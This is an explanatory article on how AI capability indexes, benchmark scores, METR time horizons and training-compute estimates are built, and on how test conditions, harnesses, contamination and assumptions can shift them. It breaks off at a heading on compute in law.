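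Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. Its *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and says that only differences between models are meaningful. A score of 160 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 60% more capable than one scoring 100.

By mid-November 2026, Epoch had switched to a Bayesian version of the index, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the average of these values and an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the model's capability, if the assumptions are right. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Epoch switched to get better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. The standard fit produces 4,000 sets of plausible values. If model A is above model B in 3,000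 of them, the estimated probability that A is more capable is 75%, which is more useful than knowing only that A's average is higher.

In September, Astra scored 166 on the ECI, 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1. When a benchmark's difficulty is close to the models' level, a 2-point lead corresponds to about 10 percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and about 4 on one like WeirdML. By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on both the ECI and the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable first.

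### What the single scale assumes

The ECI treats capability as one quantity, which the data partly contradict. Lee reports that Astra scores 170 when Epoch uses only mathematics benchmarks and 164 when it uses only software engineering benchmarks. Its overall score of 166 depends on how many benchmarks of each kind developers and testers happen to have run.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) refits the index with four abilities instead of one and adds scores for several levels of human skill. By its estimates, models in the summer of 2026 had passed every human level on scientific knowledge, were about level with a skilled generalist on tasks that involve taking actions, and still trailed human experts in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A single score would hide these differences. The four-ability version was also less stable. Four of its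 ten runs settled on a different solution, so the dates when AI would pass certain human levels moved by months or even years.

The curve also can't fit a perfect score, because no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100%. Epoch therefore records 100% as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI alone, a score of 99.9% would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it 22 points above. Other benchmarks reduce the effect in the full calculation, and Epoch includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Even so, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the choice of replacement value affects the results. It matters most for the best models, which are most likely to have perfect scores.

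A high position on either index also doesn't show that a model is good enough for a particular job. Epoch gave six models some of its own work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

### How far behind open models are

Anyone can download and run open-weight models. The gap between these models and the best closed ones therefore matters for policy, because it indicates how long governments and companies have to prepare before a new capability is available to everyone, including people who remove the safeguards.

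The gap between the leading model and the best open model was 3 points under version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and 12 under version 5, which came out on 27 October. In version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The 12-point gap counts Kimi as open, although its developer, Moonshot, hadn't released the weights yet. The best models that people could download scored 32, which would make the gap 26 points.

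The wider gap came partly from new tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and Kimi scored 34%. That test has a weight of 15%, so it accounts for 3.75 of the 12 points. The 31-point difference on HLE-Diamond adds another 3.1 points. Yet Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so an index of command-line tasks would have shown no gap.

One possible explanation is that developers had trained open models more heavily on older public tests, and those models lost that advantage when Artificial Analysis introduced new ones. The two tests with the widest gaps are public, so private questions can't explain those gaps, but both were new enough that developers had had little time to train for them. Another possible explanation is that the new tests are harder and separate strong models better. The published scores can't show which explanation is right.

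Estimates in months are easier to understand than index points. They usually measure how long ago the best closed model had the score that the best open model has now. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's scores to put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports a longer lag for cybersecurity.

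The subject explains only part of the difference between three months and six or seven. Epoch published its estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro was available to download, and the new model may have narrowed the gap in cybersecurity as well. Epoch's figure is still the better starting point for someone planning defences against cyberattacks, because the general index includes skill in physics and office work, which may be a poor guide to hacking ability. Both numbers may be unsuitable for other risks. Estimating when a downloadable model could help with biological weapons, for example, requires tests of that ability.

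### Testing the choices

The standard guide to composite indexes is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It recommends that publishers test how much their results depend on their own choices. The procedure is as follows:

1. List the choices that could reasonably have gone another way, such as which tests to include, how to convert them to one scale, how to weight them and which average to use.
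2. Recalculate the index many times with random combinations of the alternatives.
3. Report how each contestant's rank varies, or how often one beats another.
4. Work out how much of the variation comes from each choice.

The handbook calls steps 2 and 3 uncertainty analysis and step 4 sensitivity analysis. If Y is a result, such as the gap between two models, and Xᵢ is one of the choices, the usual measure is

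Sᵢ = V(E(Y | Xᵢ)) / V(Y)

The numerator is the variance that remains after averaging over all the other choices, and the denominator is the total variance. If Sᵢ is 0.6 for the weights, the weights alone account for 60% of the variation in the gap. The rest comes from other choices and from combinations of choices.

Sha and Zhao did part of this when they drew random weights for the Open LLM Leaderboard. We can do a very simple version for version 5 of the Intelligence Index, where Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. Opus is 4 percentage points ahead on FrontierCode, and Astra is 4 ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science. Each percentage point of weight moved from the coding test to the science test reduces the lead by 0.08 points, so moving about 12.5 percentage points would erase it. That is a big change for two tests that carry 15% each, so the lead is fairly robust to how weight is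 split between them. But Artificial Analysis had just moved 30% of the total weight to create version 5, and a full analysis would have to include changes on that scale.

Neither publisher appears to provide a full analysis of this kind. In January, VentureBeat reported Artificial Analysis's estimate that its index has a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, based on repeated runs of certain models. That interval covers only how much a model's score varies across runs of the same tests. It excludes the effect of the choice of tests or weights, which changed the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 by 5 points in a week.

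Epoch's interval covers more, because its calculation treats each benchmark's difficulty and slope as uncertain. Its separate scores for mathematics and software engineering also show what happens when the set of benchmarks changes. But the interval doesn't include uncertainty about the shape of the curve, the treatment of perfect scores or the use of a single scale. Epoch could refit the index with a different curve. It could also score each model only on benchmarks that predate it, to show whether the choice of newer tests favours newer models.

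Outsiders can do some of this work, as with the four-ability version of the ECI. Artificial Analysis publishes each model's results by test, so anyone can try other weights, although the frozen ratings make it hard to reconstruct the index exactly. Outsiders have a harder time checking whether a few faulty or unusual questions affect the ranking, because most of the weight is on tests with private questions or answers.

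## Benchmark percentages and the conditions of the test

Most of the scores that go into an intelligence index are percentages, and companies also quote them on their own. A statement such as "the model scored 90%" leaves out the conditions of the test:

- the harness, including what it lets the model remember between steps
- any tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code
- the number of attempts at each question
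- the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers
- the grader, which may be a person, a computer program or another language model
- contamination, which means that the model saw the questions or answers during training

Test conditions can change a score by more than the gap between rival models. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 70.3% in another.

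### One attempt or several

Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time. The chance that it fails five independent attempts is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so it succeeds at least once 83% of the time. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The chance that all five attempts succeed is only 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. A company could therefore truthfully describe the same model's success rate as 30%, 83% or 0.2%, depending on which measure it used.

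That calculation is for a single task. A model that averages 30% on a whole benchmark may have different chances on different tasks. For example, it may always solve the same 30% of tasks and never solve the others, in which case five attempts still give 30%. The average for one attempt therefore only narrows the five-attempt score to between 30% and 83%.

Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench, a test of figuring out how compiled programs work, "within four attempts". If the attempts at each task were independent, its single-attempt score could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

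The right score to use depends on how the model will be used. An attacker trying to break into a computer system needs to succeed only once and can see when an attempt has worked, so the score for several attempts is the better guide to the danger. Someone who asks an AI to fill in a tax return can't easily tell which of five versions is correct, and needs the score for one attempt. A company that lets a model handle the same kind of payment every day without supervision needs to know how likely it is to succeed every time.

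### ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so it isn't the percentage of games solved. Humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

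ARC Prize describes two harnesses in its testing policy. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets too long, the provider's own software condenses it, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from both harnesses, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports results for newer models:

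| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't name the harness. The harness is presumably the adapter, since the page lists the other three models' adapter scores. If so, Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in one harness and trails it by 2 points in the other.

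OpenAI had looked into the effect of memory in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI ran the public games again with stored reasoning and compaction. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

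OpenAI argues that tests should use these features because its products do. Comparing models with people is another reason to use the adapter, since human testers remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize says it tries to give people and AI the same test, but a model that loses its reasoning after each move faces an obstacle that the human testers didn't.

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness makes models easier to compare. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize answered OpenAI by defending a standardised approach without provider-specific settings. If every company supplies its own memory system, a higher score may come from better software around the model. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface. But using the same interface for every model favours those that write good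 notes for themselves over those trained to rely on stored reasoning.

The 70.3% score therefore measures how well GPT-6.2 Astra learns new games when it has to manage its own notes through the same interface as its rivals, while the 100% score measures how well it learns them with the memory features OpenAI built for it. The 100% score is closer to what a customer wants to know, but the 70.3% score is more useful for comparing models, as long as the reader remembers that it partly tests note-taking.

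Mixing scores from the two harnesses causes a bigger error than choosing either harness. ARC Prize's results page has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, which lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this widely repeated comparison combines two harnesses. In the Standard harness alone, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

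Neither score measures general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra's result proof of AGI. But the result shows more than that Astra can finish games by trial and error, because with the adapter it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public.

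Besides storing memories, a harness can let a model write and run code, as Astra did in ARC Prize's third setup, PRO-LONG. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no such tools.

Outside developers have achieved high scores with much weaker models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model compressed to run on a single graphics card. Its agents test ideas about a game in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition, above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the Standard harness. This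 doesn't make Qwen the better model, because Frieder credits many choices in design and training, and the Standard harness would have removed most of the design.

### Effort settings

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings in each harness:

| Effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
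| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Effort changed the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 with the adapter, so how much one condition matters can depend on another. Astra did worse with low effort than with none, and the maximum setting cost the least in both harnesses, perhaps because the model wasted fewer moves.

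Some of the variation may be due to chance, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all 12 runs in the table cost more than that.

The famous 99.9% is the highest of the six adapter scores, and it came from the "high" setting, not the maximum. Choosing the best of several results inflates a score, just as testing many variants on Arena does. The effect is tiny here, but it can decide which model leads when scores are close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index at maximum effort, but one setting lower it ties with its rivals at 62.

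### Scores that OpenAI changed after launch

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, soon withdrew it, and then published it again with different figures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page for the magazine Fortune:

| Result | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
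| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

A hallucination is a made-up answer. ExploitBench tests hacking, and FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable grew from 10 points to 20 and then shrank to 15 because Fable's score changed.

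These changes are smaller than they look in percentages. Every FrontierMath score in the table, and Astra's 97.6%, matches a whole number of correct answers out of 41. On that count, Fable's score went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then to 34, while Astra had 40. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is about 6 points for a score of 83% on 41 questions. Fable's changes are therefore no bigger than one would expect from using a different set of 41 similar questions.

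OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points with the model version, harness and run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. It said the 11.5% for Sol on ExploitBench came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and that it was considering going back to 5.5%. Some changes also helped competitors, such as Fable 5.1, whose score on the medical test HealthBench Professional rose from 56.6% to 58.1%.

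The changes don't look like a consistent attempt to favour Astra, especially since OpenAI reversed several of them within about a day. But readers couldn't tell which test conditions had changed. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card, its technical safety document, doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, said companies should report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. That would let readers tell a corrected error from a more flattering run.

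### METR's time horizon

A percentage also doesn't show how hard the questions were. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tries to express difficulty in a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mainly in software.

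Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They first paid skilled people to do the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

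P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h the model's time horizon and k the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a k of 1, the curve gives these chances:

| Task length for a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 20% |

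This model's 80% horizon is therefore three hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is only about seven minutes.

The curve is steeper for some models than for others, so the choice of threshold can change which one leads. These are METR's first estimates for two models from late 2025:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
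| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

Opus has a much longer horizon than Codex-Max at 50% but a slightly shorter one at 80%. The fitted curves cross at about 45 minutes, with Codex-Max ahead on shorter tasks and Opus on longer ones. The 50% figure may be reasonable for someone who can check the work and try again, but anyone who needs reliable results should use the 80% figure or a stricter one.

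The hours in a time horizon are human working time, though people often read them as the length of time an AI can work on its own. METR (2026) rejects that reading in a note on the method's limits. Models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve, so a model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in far less than 12 hours. A model that runs for three days without stopping doesn't necessarily have a longer horizon, because it may be slow or may be achieving nothing.

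The human times have biases in both directions. The method ignores people who gave up or ran out of time. If two people finish a hard task in three hours and three others fail, the task still counts as three hours long, although a typical worker would need longer. This tends to make the model's horizon too short. But most of the people were new to the software they were working on. In a small comparison, Kwa, West and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. If the times came from experienced employees, the model's horizon would therefore be much shorter.

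### The limits of the latest estimates

METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, but the newsletter Understanding AI points out that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that it fails. The best models solve most of METR's tasks, few of which are long. For many of the longest tasks, the human completion times are also estimates, because nobody has timed a person doing them.

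METR's figure for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours at first. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR corrected it to 12 hours in March, a 17% drop, although the model hadn't changed.

Metavert also reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is close to the longest that METR's tasks can measure. *The Task Horizon* (Poleg) charts METR's estimates for 26 models up to April 2026, so it predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. METR had already expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 in January, with version 1.1. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved almost all of it.

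The new version also affected estimates of how fast AI is progressing. METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew roughly threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth under version 1.1 at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The two figures cover different periods as well as different tasks, so the revision can explain only part of the acceleration.

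*How to game the METR plot* criticises how much people inferred from a small number of tasks. In 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon, even by accident, by training on similar tasks. The essay also suggests that the horizon may add little to an ordinary percentage score. That is partly true, because both are calculated from the same successes and failures, but the horizon also takes into account how long the tasks take humans. This makes it possible to compare models from 2019, which could do only tasks lasting seconds, with models that can do a day's work.

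METR stands by its core results but warns that many people overstate their precision. The long-term rise in time horizons from seconds to hours is far larger than the margins of error. The difference between a 12-hour and a 16-hour time horizon is much smaller than the uncertainty about either, and neither figure applies directly to jobs outside software.

### Faulty and leaked questions in SWE-bench Verified

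For a year and a half, developers of coding models competed for the top score on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and changes the code to fix it, and hidden automated tests check the result. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after human programmers screened a larger benchmark for unfair problems.

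In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently, and found that at least 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one case, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail because it used a different name.

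OpenAI chose to examine problems that its model found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. A model that failed all 82 flawed problems and solved the rest would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left for real improvement.

OpenAI also found signs of contamination in every leading model it tested, including those from Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, the models could reproduce the original programmers' fixes or specific details of the problem descriptions. The benchmark's problems and solutions had been public for years, so developers could easily have included them in training data by accident.

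Contamination can hide the effect of faulty tests. In one problem, from the web framework Django, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 used the setting because it had been trained on Django's release notes, which say that a later version introduced it. A model without that training could write equally good software and fail. Above about 84%, a higher score may therefore reflect more exposure to the original fixes instead of greater programming skill.

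OpenAI had a possible motive for abandoning the benchmark, since Anthropic held the top score. But OpenAI had also helped create the test it was criticising, and its examples are specific enough for others to check. A model that scored 80% was still almost certainly a better programmer than one that scored 20%, but the benchmark could no longer distinguish between the top models.

Keeping questions secret reduces contamination but doesn't remove it. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize organisation reports top scores only on hidden tasks, but to test a commercial model it has to send those tasks to the company's servers. It requires companies not to keep the data, and acknowledges that some may leak over time. It also compares scores on public and hidden tasks for signs of leakage, and aims to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

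### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) looked for broader weaknesses in how researchers design benchmarks. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how its makers chose the tasks and scored the answers, and what evidence the makers gave that the score supported their claims.

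Most of the papers defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness", for example, mean different things to different researchers, so two benchmarks with the same label can measure different abilities.

About 27% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, meaning their makers chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from no-calculator mathematics exams. Examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions may not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

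Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without them, readers can't tell whether a two-point lead is larger than chance would produce. On a test with 41 questions, two percentage points is less than one correct answer.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers precisely define the ability they are testing, choose questions that represent it, check for contamination, report uncertainty and analyse the kinds of mistakes models make. These recommendations address the test itself, so anyone who uses it would still need to report the harness, effort setting and number of attempts each time.

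The review counts weaknesses in published papers but doesn't measure how much they distort scores. A benchmark can rank models correctly even if its makers never ran a statistical test. The review also covers only conference papers, while companies often advertise results on tests that they or private firms built. Those tests may be better or worse than the ones in the review, but outsiders often have less information to judge them by.

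## What training-compute estimates count and leave out

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers performed to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Large models now take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under some laws, this figure determines which models need extra scrutiny. Journalists often quote it, or a cost derived from it, as a sign of how powerful a model is or how much a company spent.

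### Two ways to estimate it

Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the rules behind its public database of models. Epoch AI prefers to count the training operations.

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, or 4 FLOP. The total is therefore

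training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta gives the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the training-compute estimate. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula (6 × active parameters × training tokens) gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate 18 times too high.

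The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 40%, the result is

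(30.84 million × 3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 16% higher than the first estimate. One possible reason is that the chip-hours include time lost to interruptions. The two methods agree well here because Meta disclosed so much.

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI may estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models with known compute and uses the curve to find how much compute would usually produce those scores. Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude these estimates from any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

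### How far an estimate can move

Suppose a company says only that it trained a model on 10,000 H800 chips for 60 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak speed but slower connections. An analyst has to guess the utilisation, which depends on whether the model was learning to predict text (pretraining) or practising tasks and being rewarded for its successes (reinforcement learning). Reinforcement learning uses the chips less efficiently because the model has to write out its answers first.

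Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining on these chips and 0.05 to 0.20 for reinforcement learning. They also use a peak speed about 50% higher when a developer says it trained with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones. For the imaginary company, those assumptions give the following results:

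| Type of training | Number format | Utilisation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8-bit | 0.35 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Pretraining | 16-bit | 0.35 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 16-bit | 0.20 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Pretraining | 16-bit | 0.15 | 7.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 16-bit | 0.05 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |

The highest estimate is more than ten times the lowest, although the numbers of chips and days are the same in every row. The appendix to Denain and Wu's article uses an even lower range for reinforcement learning, 0.01 to 0.10, which would reduce the lowest estimate to 5 × 10²³.

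Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In a discussion of the news under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, commenter Vladimir Nesov lowered an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series. Nesov now thinks Anthropic may have used half as many chips as the earlier guess included, and 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Each change halves the estimate, which leaves about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

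Epoch AI attaches one of three labels to its entries. Each label corresponds to a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Label | Range | Range for an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ |

An estimate is Confident if the developer published the figure or if the only thing missing is the utilisation of an ordinary language model. The estimate for the medical model MedBERT is Likely because its developers said they used one chip for a week but didn't give the number format, which could change the result by a factor of four. The estimate for GPT-4 is Speculative because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. The label also covers parameter count and dataset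 size and reflects the least certain of the three, so the compute figure is sometimes more certain than its label indicates.

### Work outside the final run

Training compute normally refers to the final run, the one that produces the released model. Before it, developers run smaller experiments, abandon some attempts and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with everything that three companies spent on computing for research and development:

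| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, come from their IPO filings. The cost of the final runs is less certain. Denain and Wu converted Epoch AI's compute estimates to dollars using assumed utilisation and an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated final-run spending, and its cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the video models, final runs' share of MiniMax's total falls to about 12%, though that is too low because the total still includes research on video.

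These are shares of spending. Final runs' share of FLOP would be higher, since experiments use chips less efficiently. If final runs take 10% of the money at a utilisation of 0.4, and everything else runs at 0.2, final runs still account for only 18% of the FLOP.

Leaving out the experiments makes little difference when judging how capable the finished model is, but it matters much more when judging what the model took to build. The gap also suggests that a competitor who already knows which ideas work could match a leading model for far less than the leader spent, although three companies are too few to test this properly.

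A final-run figure can also leave out computation that affects the model's ability. Developers use existing models to write synthetic training data, and they distil stronger models by training a new model on the stronger one's answers. The formula counts the tokens the new model learns from but not the compute used to produce them. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic said that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. An estimate for MiniMax's models would include none of the compute used to train Claude.

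Training-compute estimates also exclude computation after release. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Total compute from use therefore matches training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or about 47 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, instead of 500, uses roughly 100 times as much compute on the question. It may perform much better as a result, even though its training compute is unchanged.

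### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025 many news reports said that DeepSeek had built a rival to the best American models for less than $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, partly because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips.

The $5.576 million figure came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million GPU-hours it had used on H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report says that this covers only the official training of DeepSeek-V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries. The excitement was about DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later put the cost of that step at $294,000.

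DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was calculated correctly, but many readers took it as the cost of developing the model and compared it with American companies' total spending. If final runs had made up the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute as they did for the three companies above, its total R&D compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This is only a rough illustration, because those shares cover all the models a company released over a year, while the $5.6 million covers one model.

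A fairer comparison uses the same measure for both models. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. So DeepSeek's training was much cheaper than Meta's, but by nowhere near the factor of a thousand that a reader would infer from comparing $5.6 million with OpenAI's $5 billion.

### Compute in law

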